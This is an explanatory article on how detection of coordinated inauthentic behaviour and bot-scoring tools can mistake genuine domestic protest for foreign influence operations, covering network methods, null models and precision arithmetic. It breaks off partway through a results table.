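# When detection of influence operations flags genuine domestic dissent as foreign manipulation

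## What does it mean to flag dissent as foreign manipulation by mistake?

On 31 July 2018 Facebook deleted the event page for "No Unite the Right 2 – DC", a protest planned for that August in Washington, because people using false identities ran one of the groups behind it. According to *Removing Bad Actors on Facebook* (Gleicher, 2018), five genuine groups were co-hosting the protest and more than 600 users had said they would go.

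An influence operation is an organised effort, often on behalf of a state, to shape public debate while hiding who is behind it. Since 2016, social media companies have built software and hired investigators to find such operations, and security firms, universities, governments and AI companies now do the same. They mostly look for accounts that post the same material at nearly the same time, accounts whose owners conceal their identity, and messages that suit a rival government. Citizens with a sincere grievance can match all of these patterns. They share slogans, they use pseudonyms when an employer or a ministry might punish them, and sometimes a hostile state agrees with them. If a detector or an official mistakes them for part of an operation, they may lose their accounts, their audience or their credibility.

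Foreign influence operations are common, which makes the mistake harder to avoid. Meta, which owns Facebook, has found networks originating in 81 countries and aimed at 135 since it began reporting on them. Its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) lists 53 networks from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China. In October 2026, the platform X suspended 13,000 accounts that it linked to operations involving the same three countries, but it did not disclose how many belonged to each, according to *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (Sunil, 2026).

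Whether these operations persuade anybody is a separate question. Spamouflage, a long-running campaign with likely links to China, used accounts that posed as American voters before the November 2026 midterm elections. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who has tracked the campaign, saw "no chance it tips the balance in any real political conversation" (Tang, 2026, *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*). He thought it did more damage by harassing members of the Chinese diaspora into silence.

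### Who does the detecting

Much of the work begins with either a tip or a classifier, a program that sorts accounts, posts or groups into "operation" or "genuine", usually by computing a score and applying a cutoff. Investigators then review what the software has found. If they conclude that they have found an operation, the platform carries out a takedown, removing a set of accounts, pages or events as one operation. Meta explains on its *Security* page that it removes each network whole because this makes it harder for the operators to come back. If investigators draw the boundary of the network too wide, the takedown also removes any genuine users inside it.

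No single organization sees the whole of an operation. A platform knows how its accounts interact and has technical signals that link them, but it knows little of what happens elsewhere. Police and intelligence agencies can trace connections outside the platform, which is why Facebook built relationships with the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security before the 2018 midterms. Nathaniel Gleicher, then the company's head of cybersecurity policy, describes these arrangements in a post in the series that began with *How Does Facebook Investigate Cyber Threats and Information Operations?* (Stamos, 2018). Commercial firms and academic groups watch from outside. The security firm FireEye alerted Facebook to an Iranian network in July 2018, and Graphika, a New York company that maps online communities, reported the Spamouflage accounts in 2026.

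AI companies have joined more recently, and they can see the operators' instructions, which the others cannot. In August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote their requests in Russian, asked mostly for comments in English, and told the model to remove any linguistic clue that they were Russian. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) traces those comments to a sham think tank stocked with copied academic articles. Even with this evidence, OpenAI could not determine how a handful of real people in Israel, who seemed to have represented the think tank at conferences, were connected to the operators in Russia.

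### Where "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" came from

The present system grew out of the 2016 American election. Stamos, who was Facebook's chief security officer, describes two organised attempts to interfere in it through the platform. Groups tied to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, stole emails and used social media to press the contents on journalists. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm", ran fake accounts meant to sow division. CJR's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021) recounts that some of the agency's groups took up Black Lives Matter and other causes, and filled with posts from real users who believed in the cause. The difficulty of separating foreign manipulation from genuine dissent was therefore present from the start, since many real people were posting in groups run by fake accounts.

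Facebook needed a rule that would cover such groups without making the company a judge of political opinion. From July 2018 its removal announcements used the phrase "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", and that December Gleicher (2018) published a short video to explain it. The term meant groups of accounts that work together while misleading others about who they are or what they are doing. Researchers adopted the term, which *Navigating Coordination and Inauthentic Behaviour* (Giglietto, Graham and Righetti, 2026) traces to platform rules, mainly Meta's. This origin matters because a company can rewrite its rules. By 2021 Facebook's definition required that a network rely centrally on fake accounts. Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, applies the term to "particularly sophisticated" deception in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to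 evade detection or appear authentic. It no longer requires, as an earlier version did, that the operators primarily seek to manipulate public debate. Other platforms use other wording, and Grégoire (2021) complains in *The Authenticity Assessment*, a guide for outside investigators, that nobody has ever defined the term clearly.

In *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, Gleicher gives a practical reason for judging behaviour rather than content. Most of what covert campaigns post is not provably false, and would be acceptable political speech if it came from authentic people. Content is also weak evidence of whether a post came from an operator or a real person, because operators copy real posts to build an audience, and real people share the operators' memes without knowing where they came from.

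This is a sound reason, and the rule protects opinions from removal just for being unpopular. But it depends heavily on the word "inauthentic". Facebook's broader 2021 definition of influence operations, "coordinated efforts to manipulate or corrupt public debate for a strategic goal", would cover a fair amount of ordinary campaigning if there were no need to show deception. The researcher Shannon McGregor, quoted in CJR, pointed out that campaigns routinely enlist supporters in coordinated posting. The rule can also miss harmful activity. A leaked internal Facebook report concluded that the company's focus on fake accounts had kept it from acting against real people who were plotting the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Congress.

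### Three judgements in one flag

Calling a set of accounts a foreign influence operation means judging that the accounts act together, that they hide who they are, and that a foreign power directs them. Each judgment needs its own evidence. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes acting together from hiding, since activists are typically coordinated and authentic, while a fake account working alone may be inauthentic without being coordinated.

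Three hypothetical cases show that coordination, hidden identity and foreign direction can occur separately. A tenants' union asks its members to post the same paragraph about rents at six on Friday evening. They act together, but they use their own names and no foreign power is involved. A nurse attacks the health ministry under an invented name and a borrowed photograph, but she works alone and takes orders from no one. A retired diplomat writes columns that a foreign embassy commissions and approves, but does so alone and discloses the arrangement at the foot of each column.

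Two of the judgements can also be right while the third is wrong. A property developer's publicity firm might run forty fake accounts posing as local residents who praise the new tower, a campaign that is coordinated and hidden but entirely local. Exiled students might post together under false names, to protect their families, and address readers in the country they fled. Their campaign is coordinated, hidden and run from abroad, but no government directs it.

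Meta defines "foreign interference" as coordinated inauthentic behaviour whose operators are not in the same country as the audience they target. An older version referred to behaviour "conducted on behalf of a foreign or government actor". Under the current wording, the students would qualify if they also took steps to evade detection, regardless of who, if anyone, was behind them. In the opposite case, operators are in a country they target but work for foreigners. Meta removed a likely example in the first half of 2026, a network of 38 accounts and pages that originated in France and Spain and targeted France and seven African countries. Its investigators concluded that the operators were freelancers, likely working for Russian individuals who wanted to obscure the network's origin. Attribution, the judgement about who runs an account or campaign and from which country, therefore has to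 establish both where the operators are and who directs them.

### Four kinds of error

The simplest error is to take a real person for a fake one, and people can make it without a classifier. In October 2026, after Ukrainian drones struck data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex, viral posts announced that Russian-run accounts had fallen silent among supporters of Germany's AfD party, Donald Trump's MAGA movement and the British party Reform UK. Six of these posts drew 6.3 million views. The chart most often cited as proof measured automated web traffic from Yandex's network, most of it from the company's own search crawler, and did not count social media accounts. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* reports that in the AfD communities the firm follows, 1,022 accounts published 40,365 posts on the Sunday of the last strike, compared with 42,040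 posts from 1,037 accounts a week earlier. That is a fall of 4 per cent, while Sunday totals had moved by as much as 38 per cent in the preceding weeks. The comparison removes the viral posts' evidence that accounts in these communities were Russian-run, but it does not prove that every one belongs to a sincere German voter, since an operation could have run from outside Yandex's data centres.

Collateral removal happens when a platform removes real people along with an influence operation that had joined them, or that they had joined. The Washington protest is the standard example, and the digital rights group EFF (2018) objected that Facebook gave its real organisers no chance to explain themselves. In such a case, the platform may be right that the operation was inauthentic, but it removes too much. Meta's policy now allows the company to remove the violators and let uninvolved people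 and communities stay, but does not require it to do so.

A covert domestic campaign can also be mislabeled as foreign. CJR describes an American marketing firm, with clients such as the conservative group Turning Point USA, that recruited teenagers to pose as unaffiliated voters and comment online. Calling those accounts Russian would have been a mistake, even though it would have been right to remove them as deceptive. By CJR's account, people in 2018 were blaming Russia for almost every misinformation campaign. Facebook was more careful about the network behind the Washington event. It had found links to the Internet Research Agency, but Stamos declined to name a culprit, partly because anyone could have copied the agency's by then well-known techniques, and partly because authentic political groups had interacted with its material before.

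The remaining error is guilt by association, in which somebody uses a small real operation to discredit a large real movement. The conclusion may be false even if every factual statement behind it is true. Operators look for existing quarrels to join. EDMO's *The greatest threat to European information integrity* (2026) notes that Reuters reported in November 2026 on an internal EU assessment of a covert Russian network that had tried to exploit riots in France. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, likely from China, that had latched on to American worries about data centres, with no meaningful reach beyond their own activity. The presence of such accounts is no evidence that anybody else in the quarrel is insincere. Exaggerating their importance may help the operators, some of whom try to convince the public that foreign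 influence is more effective than it is, a tactic that Facebook calls "perception hacking".

### How to express the size of the error

A false positive is a genuine account or community that someone wrongly flags as part of an operation. The false positive rate is the share of genuine accounts that a detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really belong to an operation. The last two are easy to confuse. A dissident wants to know the false positive rate, because it is the chance that the detector will flag someone like her, while a moderator deciding whether to delete the flagged accounts needs the precision, because it is the share of those deletions that would be correct.

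Recall is the share of an operation's accounts that the detector finds. Loosening the detector's cutoff generally raises recall but also flags more genuine accounts. The base rate is the share of all accounts examined that belong to an operation. When the base rate is low, even a detector that seldom flags a genuine account can produce a list made up mostly of genuine accounts, because they far outnumber the operation's accounts.

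These measures suit mistaken identity, and they can also cover collateral removal if someone counts the genuine accounts caught in a takedown. They do not cover the other two errors. Even if a detector had perfect precision, so that every account on its list was a proven fake, an official could still name the wrong country or cite the list as proof that the thousands of people marching in protest were fake too.

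## How does software detect coordination, and why does real protest look similar?

People outside a platform cannot look up who owns an account, but with a few million public posts they can see which accounts do the same things. Researchers use these posts to build a coordination network, a graph that links accounts that share the same items or act at nearly the same time, and then search it for tightly linked groups. The graph can link two accounts that have never followed or answered each other, so it can reveal connections that their public conversations do not show. Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2026) surveyed 125 papers in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* and found that the network methods among them follow much the same steps.

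### From posts to a group of suspects

Researchers begin by collecting posts, usually all those published between two dates that contain certain hashtags or keywords. Comparing every account with every other takes a lot of computing, so they usually keep only the most active accounts. For the British general election of 2019, Nizzoli and colleagues collected 11 million tweets and kept the 1 per cent of users who had shared the most retweets. Those 10,782 accounts had produced 39 per cent of the tweets.

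In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026), Silva, Pote and colleagues instead require each account to have at least ten posts of the relevant kind and at least ten different items, and each item to have at least ten users. In their data on a Cuban operation, 428 of the operation's 503 accounts passed at least one version of this filter, compared with only 1,505 of the 30,099 control accounts, which were ordinary accounts that discussed related subjects at the same time. The genuine users who remain are an unusually active 5 per cent, and a campaign organiser is more likely to be among them than somebody who posted twice.

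The next step is a table that records how often each account used each hashtag, link or repost. Sharing a rare item is better evidence of a connection than sharing a popular one, so researchers commonly weight the counts with a formula from text search called TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". In the version that Silva and colleagues use, $N$ is the number of accounts, $n_j$ is the number that used item $j$, and $c_{aj}$ is how many times account $a$ used it. The weighted entry is

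$$x_{aj} = c_{aj}\,\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{N}{n_j}\right)$$

Each account now has a row of weighted numbers, which one can treat as an arrow in a space with one dimension per item. The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar the accounts are:

$$s_{ab} = \frac{\sum_j x_{aj}x_{bj}}{\sqrt{\sum_j x_{aj}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j x_{bj}^2}}$$

It is 0 if the accounts share nothing and 1 if they use the same items in the same proportions.

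To see what the weighting does, suppose a dataset holds 1,000 accounts. Of these, 500 have used #rent, 100 have used #council, and 10 have used #MillStreet, the name of a block of flats that the council wants to demolish. The weights are ln 3 = 1.10, ln 11 = 2.40 and ln 101 = 4.62. Three of the accounts posted as follows, with the weighted entry after each count.

| Account | #rent | #MillStreet | #council |
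|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 uses, 3.30 | 2 uses, 9.23 | none |
| Ben | 1 use, 1.10 | 2 uses, 9.23 | none |
| Cleo | 4 uses, 4.39 | none | 1 use, 2.40 |

For Ana and Ben, the top of the fraction is 3.30 × 1.10 + 9.23 × 9.23, or 88.8. The lengths of their arrows, 9.80 and 9.30, multiply to 91.1, so their similarity is 88.8 / 91.1, or 0.97. The same calculation gives 0.30 for Ana and Cleo and 0.10 for Ben and Cleo. With the raw counts, Ana would have looked almost as similar to Cleo (0.81) as to Ben (0.87), because all three talk about rent.

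The software then removes links weaker than a chosen cutoff. At 0.5, only the link between Ana and Ben remains. Mannocci and colleagues observe that researchers typically choose the cutoff arbitrarily, and that a value suited to one dataset may not suit another. Many researchers also apply a time window, counting a shared action only if both accounts performed it within a set interval. In the surveyed papers, this interval ranges from one second to eleven days. If Ben posted #MillStreet four minutes after Ana, a five-minute window could link them, but a one-minute window would not.

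Finally, an algorithm extracts dense groups, which are sets of accounts with more or stronger links to each other than to everyone else. Louvain, a widely used algorithm, divides the whole graph into communities. Some researchers instead cut weak links until the graph splits into separate pieces, and treat each piece as a group.

The calculation gives the same result whether Ana and Ben live in the block or work for a publicity firm whose client wants the site left alone.

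### Why protest leaves the same traces

Weighting for rarity makes small causes stand out. A campaign about one building, one pension rule or one tax uses hashtags and links that few other people use, and its supporters use them repeatedly. For example, Nizzoli and colleagues studied British election data by gradually raising the threshold for link strength, rather than fixing a cutoff, and watching which communities held together. The large communities of Labour and Conservative supporters had a tightly coordinated core and many loosely coordinated members. Three small communities consisted almost entirely of strongly coordinated accounts. One attacked Labour over antisemitism, another campaigned for women born in the 1950s who had lost out when the state pension age rose, and the third campaigned against the "loan charge", a tax on disguised pay. Most of the loan charge campaigners were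 still linked when only the strongest tenth of all links remained.

Nizzoli and colleagues identified the pension and tax campaign communities from what they posted, so a few of the accounts could have been fake. But both campaigns were about real grievances, and a rule that treated the most tightly coordinated groups in the election as the most likely influence operations would have ranked both near the top.

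Ordinary campaigning practices produce this tightness. Organisers circulate a petition and a paragraph to copy because busy supporters find a ready-made text easier to send. Researchers look for shared links and near-identical texts, so their methods connect each supporter who follows the instructions to all the others. Campaigns also settle on one hashtag so that people can find each other. One technique in the survey by Mannocci and colleagues measures coordination by how far users converge on the same few hashtags, whether or not anybody organised this. Campaigns agree on posting times because a message gets more attention when many people send it at once, which is why the tenants' union imagined earlier would choose six on Friday evening.

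Short time windows offer protesters some protection. According to the survey, manipulation is often highly synchronised and shows up in short windows, whereas spontaneous human activity is looser and needs longer ones. Software that looks for similar posts within ten seconds of each other might therefore miss a crowd that takes up a slogan over an afternoon, but it might still flag union members who agree to post at the same minute, since they have planned their timing as an operation would.

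Some researchers also look for days when more accounts than usual are created, on the theory that operators create accounts in batches. But a shooting or a sudden change in the law can also bring in people who had no reason to post before. Anonymity is another trait that protesters and operators share. Participants in the Arab Spring, the uprisings of 2011, hid their identities to escape surveillance and reprisals. The survey classifies dissidents and anonymous protesters separately, as "inauthentic" but harmless, and its authors warn that somebody could misuse detection tools to silence them.

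Protest movements tend to have a few very active organisers and many supporters who mostly repeat them, but some analysts read highly central accounts in a network as a sign of a planned hierarchy. In the British data, Labour's supporters formed a similar network, with a few hubs connected to many minor accounts. Nizzoli and colleagues say earlier work had found this pattern useful for studying manipulation.

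A coordinated group can deliberately deceive people without running an influence operation. In June 2020 teenagers used TikTok to organise mass bookings for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa that they did not plan to attend, and the rally had many empty seats. The survey reports that Facebook's head of security would not have treated this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because the teenagers used no fake accounts and did not try to mislead Facebook's users. That judgment depended on knowing who the participants were and whom they were deceiving, which the pattern of their posts would not have shown.

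### When operators and activists share a crowd

Influence operations and real protest can leave similar traces in the data, and in some cases the two are also mixed. In *Disinformation as Collaborative Work*, Starbird, Arif and Wilson (2019) argue that crowds take part in influence operations as well as being targeted by them. Paid operators may start or steer a conversation, but volunteers contribute much of it, for their own reasons and often without knowing that an operation exists. The paper borrows the term "unwitting agents" from Bittman, who practised disinformation for the Soviet bloc before he defected in 1968. He applied it to journalists who printed planted stories in good faith. Starbird and colleagues consider it a persistent challenge for researchers and platforms to tell orchestrated activity from spontaneous crowd behaviour.

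Influence operations and real protest can look very similar, as the argument about Black Lives Matter in 2016 shows. A team at the University of Washington had gathered 58.8 million tweets about shootings in the United States to study how activists on different sides framed the issue. Weeks after publishing that work, they realised that their data included tweets from an influence operation, because they recognised some of the names on a list Twitter had given Congress of 2,752 accounts belonging to the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm. The team went back to the data and, in Arif, Stewart and Starbird (2018), *Acting the Part*, reported that 29 of the accounts were well embedded in the flow of retweets, some among supporters of Black Lives Matter and others among its opponents.

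The researchers had studied these communities closely but did not identify the operators until Twitter named them, so a careful outsider can mistake an operator for an activist. But the national argument about police shootings that they had set out to study was still a domestic one, despite the operators' 29 accounts. Arif and colleagues describe sincere activists interacting with accounts that they may not have recognised as fakes.

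A coordination network can group real people with an influence operation because they shared its posts. Suppose an operator writes a post about a police shooting, and 300 people who are angry about the shooting share it. The network then links them to one another and to any other fake accounts that shared the post. If they share the operator's posts often enough, they end up in the same dense group as the operator. The links are accurate because these people did spread the operation's material. More precise measurement will not settle whether they belong to the operation, because that depends on whether "belonging" means helping it or working for it.

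### How much similarity would coincidence produce?

A null model estimates how much accounts would resemble each other if they acted independently. Comparing real accounts with this estimate should remove the links that arise by chance. Silva and colleagues start by observing that very active accounts overlap a great deal even without coordinating.

Their null model is easiest to picture as a long list with two columns, an account and a hashtag, and one line for every use. Leave the accounts where they are and shuffle the hashtags. Every account is still exactly as active as before, and every hashtag exactly as popular, but any connection between particular accounts and particular hashtags is gone. Full shuffles would be too slow for every pair, so the method approximates them by drawing hashtags at random from the same list. For a given pair of activity levels, it makes $B$ = 100,000 draws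 and counts how many, $\beta$, give a similarity at least as high as the real one. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+\beta}{1+B}$$

In the Cuban data, two pairs of accounts both had a hashtag similarity near 0.74. One pair was not very active, and fewer than one in a hundred random pairs at that level of activity would be as similar (p < 0.01). The other pair was much more active, and more than nine in ten random pairs at its level would be at least as similar (p > 0.9). In this null model, the median similarity between equally active accounts rises from about 0.2 when each has used hashtags ten times to over 0.9 when each has used them 500 times. A fixed cutoff such as 0.7 would therefore flag accounts just because they are very active.

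Silva and colleagues conclude that the quieter pair is probably coordinated and the busier pair is not. Both conclusions are slightly stronger than the p-values support. A high p-value means only that the hashtags provide no evidence of coordination. A single low p-value is weak evidence when so many pairs are tested. In a sample of about 800,000 linked pairs, a threshold of 0.01 could let several thousand through by chance. The method therefore multiplies the p-values that a pair receives for hashtags, links and reposts, and its best-performing version multiplies again across all of an account's partners. It uses the product to rank accounts by suspicion, but the product is not a probability, because the tests are not independent and the method does not correct for the number of tests.

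This null model helps protesters who post a lot, but it helps less when they care about something unusual. Shuffling assumes that any account might have picked any hashtag, in proportion to the hashtag's popularity, but people facing a pension cut don't choose hashtags that way. Two campaigners who have never heard of each other will share more rare items than the shuffled list predicts. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the null model ignores topics and communities, so overlap may reflect shared interests. The model also ignores when people posted.

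*Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) takes the items that two accounts share as given and tests whether the accounts acted on them unusually close together in time. For each shared item, it measures the average gap between one account's action and the other's next action, then compares it with the gaps in 100 randomised versions of the data. This avoids having to choose a time window but requires deciding what to randomise. The paper tries four null models, each of which treats different things as chance.

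The *uniform-modality* model spreads actions of each type, such as reposting, evenly over the whole period in which anyone in the data performed them, so it counts nearly every pattern in time as possible coordination, including people sleeping at night. The *uniform-account* model spreads each account's actions over the period in which that account was active. This makes two accounts that existed only during the same week less suspicious for both acting that week, but daily rhythms and reactions to news still look like coordination.

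The *account-activity* model keeps the date of each action and redraws the hour from the account's own habits on that day of the week, so two office workers both posting at lunchtime is no longer treated as a sign of coordination. To account for a video that everybody sees at once, the *item-virality* model instead redraws the time of each action from the times at which all accounts acted on the same item. Two people who repost a viral video in the same minute as a thousand others are then no more synchronised than the model predicts.

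Iannucci and colleagues applied all four models to 26 labelled operations and seven types of action, such as hashtags, links and replies. The operation's signal was strong enough for a practical algorithm to detect in 84 per cent of the resulting combinations under the uniform-modality model, 81 per cent under uniform-account, 54 per cent under account-activity and 36 per cent under item-virality. The accounts and posts were the same each time, so the differences came from how each model defined coincidence.

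The item-virality model could help protect protesters, who often react together to the same footage, but it detected no measurable coordination in half of the combinations, although every one involved a labelled operation. Part of the reason is a gap in the data. If only two accounts in the sample posted a link, those two supply the whole record of how it spread, so the model has no basis for treating their closeness as unusual. Iannucci and colleagues also say that, more generally, a null model that attributes more to chance fits ordinary accounts better but attributes some real coordination to chance as well. None of the four models accounts for both personal habits and viral items.

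Their mathematics suggests another reason why protest attracts attention. They turn each pair's p-value into a score, $-\ln p - 1$, which averages zero for independent pairs. A coordinated group of $k$ accounts among $n$ then appears as a block of raised scores in a large table. One practical test, which uses the table's largest eigenvalue, detects the block if its average score exceeds

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}}{k-1}$$

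Among 10,000 accounts, a group of 20 needs an average score of about 5.3 to be detected, equivalent to a typical p-value of 0.002 for every pair. A group of 100 needs only 1.0, equivalent to about 0.13. The formula assumes that pairs are independent of each other and that everyone in the group coordinates equally, which is rarely true. Still, it implies that a large, loosely synchronised group can be easier to find than a small, tightly synchronised one, and a popular movement is usually larger than the team running an influence operation.

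A dense cluster of accounts is also weak evidence of a campaign, because clustering algorithms return groups from any graph, even a random one. Iannucci and colleagues found groups that were significantly denser than chance in almost every combination they examined, whether or not those groups were the operation, and some consisted mostly of control accounts. They also cite a 2025 study in which Valeria Pantè and others reassessed earlier claims that different states had coordinated their operations on Twitter. Once Pantè and her colleagues included ordinary accounts in the comparison, they found no statistical evidence of that coordination.

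### Why coordination does not show that an account is fake or foreign

Even with a null model that accounted perfectly for habits, interests and viral items, software would still correctly detect coordination among the tenants who agreed to post at six on Friday. Better statistics reduce the number of people flagged by coincidence, but they don't keep citizens from being flagged when they are actually organised, as most effective protesters are.

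Deciding whether the accounts are fake takes other evidence. Researchers commonly use a bot score, which estimates how automated an account is. But in the British data, Nizzoli and colleagues found that coordination was largely unrelated to both bot scores and Twitter's suspensions. Mannocci and colleagues explain in their survey that bot scores are also a poor measure of authenticity. Some bots openly identify themselves as bots, and paid trolls and frightened dissidents both type their own posts under false names.

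These methods also cannot show that an account is foreign, because hashtags, links, reposts and posting times do not identify an employer or a government.

Software that combines several kinds of behavioural evidence can still flag genuine campaigners. *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues, 2025) compares loose methods, which accept coordination in any one type of action, with strict ones, which require it in all of them. The strict methods flag only the most tightly coordinated accounts. They would spare a casual supporter who shared one petition, but would still flag a campaign's most dedicated members, who use its hashtag, share its links and repost its leaders.

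### Detectors that learn from labelled examples

Another family of methods trains a classifier on accounts that a platform has already named as part of an operation, so that it can recognise similar ones. Some now use large language models. Kanakaris and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, represent the spread of a post as a branching tree of retweets and convert the tree into text. They give this text to a language model with the post's content and some similar past examples, and the model classifies whether the activity is a coordinated disinformation campaign. Methods of this kind produce a yes or no that a platform can act on automatically. The survey advises caution here because coordination comes in degrees, which a binary label hides.

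Other methods ignore the text of posts. In *Beyond Content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) studied 12,064 Reddit users, including 99 accounts that Reddit had linked to the Internet Research Agency. They tracked what response each user had recently received and whether the user then started a thread, commented, replied or waited. From this they estimated each user's "policy", the probability of each choice in each situation, and trained a classifier on the policies. It separated the linked accounts from ordinary users somewhat better than a classifier trained on what the users wrote.

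Half of the labelled accounts devoted a median of 85 per cent of their actions to starting threads, compared with 5 per cent for ordinary users. They were about twice as likely to post again within a minute, and over three times as likely to then fall silent for more than three days. Many began by starting several threads in quick succession, whereas new users usually begin by replying to someone. This difference helped the classifier work from an account's first three actions.

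These are reasonable signs of a troll farm on Reddit between 2015 and 2018. They would also fit somebody who opens an account to publicise a march, posts the details in every local forum, and goes quiet until the next march. To learn how the classifier would treat that person, researchers would have to compare the trolls with activists as well as ordinary users, most of whom are not organising anything.

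Reddit's labels may also be wrong. The classifier consistently marked three of the 99 accounts as ordinary users, which counts as an error in each case. Schneider and colleagues read the accounts' posts and found no clear sign of state influence. They suggest that Reddit may have flagged the accounts wrongly or relied on private data such as IP addresses. The accounts might also have been operators' personal profiles. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct, and a classifier trained on Reddit's list will reproduce any mistakes in it.

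## How often are the classifiers wrong when tested?

Published error rates for these classifiers range from almost zero to almost 100 per cent. On campaigns it had already seen, one classifier was correct for 98 per cent of the activity it flagged. In a 2026 test on 26 operations, a method that pooled seven types of action typically returned groups in which fewer than a quarter of the accounts belonged to the operation. Much of the gap comes from how researchers build the tests, particularly how many genuine accounts they include.

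### The arithmetic of rare operations

Suppose a platform examines 1,000,000 accounts, and an operation runs 1,000 of them. The platform's detector has a recall of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. It flags 900 of the operation's accounts and 9,990 of the 999,000 genuine ones. Its precision is 900 / 10,890, or about 8 per cent, so eleven of every twelve flagged accounts are genuine. In general, with base rate $b$, recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$,

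$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

With the base rate and recall held where they are, the false positive rate decides how good the list is.

| False positive rate | Operated accounts flagged | Genuine accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 900 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.09% | 900 | 899 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90% |

The detector would flag equal numbers of operated and genuine accounts if its false positive rate were about 0.09 per cent. Most tests are too small to confirm a rate that low. A detector that makes no mistakes on 500 genuine accounts could still plausibly have a false positive rate as high as 0.6 per cent, which in this example would mean flagging nearly 6,000 genuine users.

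A list on which only 8 per cent of the accounts are operated can still help an investigator, because that is about one account in twelve, compared with one in 1,000 before the check. If she then applied another check with the same error rates, 810 operated accounts and about 100 genuine ones would remain, a precision of 89 per cent. But that figure holds only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes, and a union member who uses the union's hashtag and also posts at the agreed minute is likely to be wrongly flagged by both.

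The 1 per cent false positive rate is also an average, and the rate for campaigners may be much higher. Suppose 10,000 of the genuine accounts belong to organised campaigners, and the detector flags half of them but only 0.5 per cent of the other genuine accounts. The overall rate is still about 1 per cent, but campaigners are a hundred times as likely to be flagged as other genuine users.

### The record of bot detectors

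Differences this large between groups have occurred in practice. Botometer was for years the most popular program for scoring how automated a Twitter account looked. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) tested it on accounts that undoubtedly belonged to people. In April 2018, at the usual cutoff, it classified 47 per cent of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots. By May 2019 the figure was 0.4 per cent, but the program still misclassified 17.7 per cent of Reuters journalists and 35.9 per cent of staff at the German news agency dpa. They suspect that the developers had added members of Congress to the training data as examples of humans, which would not have improved the results for anybody else.

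Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tracked the Botometer scores of 4,134 accounts for three months. The accounts included politicians, self-declared bots, and others that Botometer's developers had labelled as human or bot. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then resampled the data so that 15 per cent of accounts were bots, matching an earlier estimate for Twitter as a whole. At a strict cutoff used in a study of German elections, 41 per cent of the flagged accounts were human, and Botometer missed about 80 per cent of the bots. When the human accounts all belonged to German politicians, 76 per cent of the flagged accounts were human.

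The developers replied that some of the German politicians might have partly automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians the program had flagged and found one whose Facebook posts appeared automatically on Twitter. Most of the others had hardly tweeted. The developers also released a new version, and Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accept that it performed better.

A base rate of 15 per cent makes the program look more accurate than it would if bots were rarer. The results for all the accounts combined imply a false positive rate of roughly 2.5 per cent. If only one account in 1,000 were a bot, more than 99 per cent of the accounts the program flagged would be human.

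Gallwitz and Kreil also obtained the list of 197,971 accounts that a published study of tweets about vaccines had classified as bots. They took every 1,500th account, which gave them 132, and examined the 121 that still existed. They found 116 people with no sign of automation, many of them doctors and health researchers, and five harmless automated accounts. This is strong evidence that the study's count was wrong, but weaker evidence for Gallwitz and Kreil's broader suspicion that malicious bots hardly exist, because Twitter may have deleted the worst accounts before they looked.

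People behind Botometer have since conceded much of the general criticism. In *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe a field "plagued by widespread biases, hyped results, and misconceptions". Yang, who maintained Botometer, advised users not to treat every account above an arbitrary score as a bot. When Elon Musk's team used Botometer to estimate that 33 per cent of visible Twitter accounts were fake or spam, Yang told the BBC that the figure "doesn't mean anything", according to Techdirt's *Creator Of Botometer Goes On Media Tour*.

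Comparing one detector with another can give false reassurance. *Russian propaganda on social media during the 2022 invasion of Ukraine* (2022) reports that Botometer classified 25.3 per cent of a sample of 2,661 accounts as bots, and that another program, Bot Sentinel, flagged 26.5 per cent. But the programs agreed on only 61.9 per cent of the individual accounts, and they would have agreed on 61.6 per cent if each had flagged the same proportion at random. Disagreement is unsurprising because Bot Sentinel looks for inappropriate behaviour more broadly, but the similar totals do not validate either program.

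### Known campaigns and new ones

Bot detectors classify accounts one at a time. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (Vargas, Emami and Traynor, 2020) instead tested whether software could distinguish a coordinated operation from a genuine community that also coordinates. The test used ten campaigns that Twitter had removed and linked to states, and four genuine communities: members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, academics and security researchers, and randomly chosen accounts.

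For each community and each day in 2018 and 2019, the researchers built six coordination networks. Five linked accounts that did the same thing within one minute of each other, such as posting the same text or hashtag, and the sixth linked accounts that retweeted each other. The researchers then described the networks with 42 numbers, including how many accounts had links and how large the biggest connected group was. Their classifier, a random forest, took a majority vote among 100 decision trees trained on the previous 60 days. It judged a whole community's activity over a day or a week, not whether individual accounts were fake.

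They tested it with two operations for every 18 genuine communities and with five for every 15. They also tested it on campaigns from its training data and on campaigns and communities outside that data. The weekly results were as follows.

| Test | Operations : genuine communities | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
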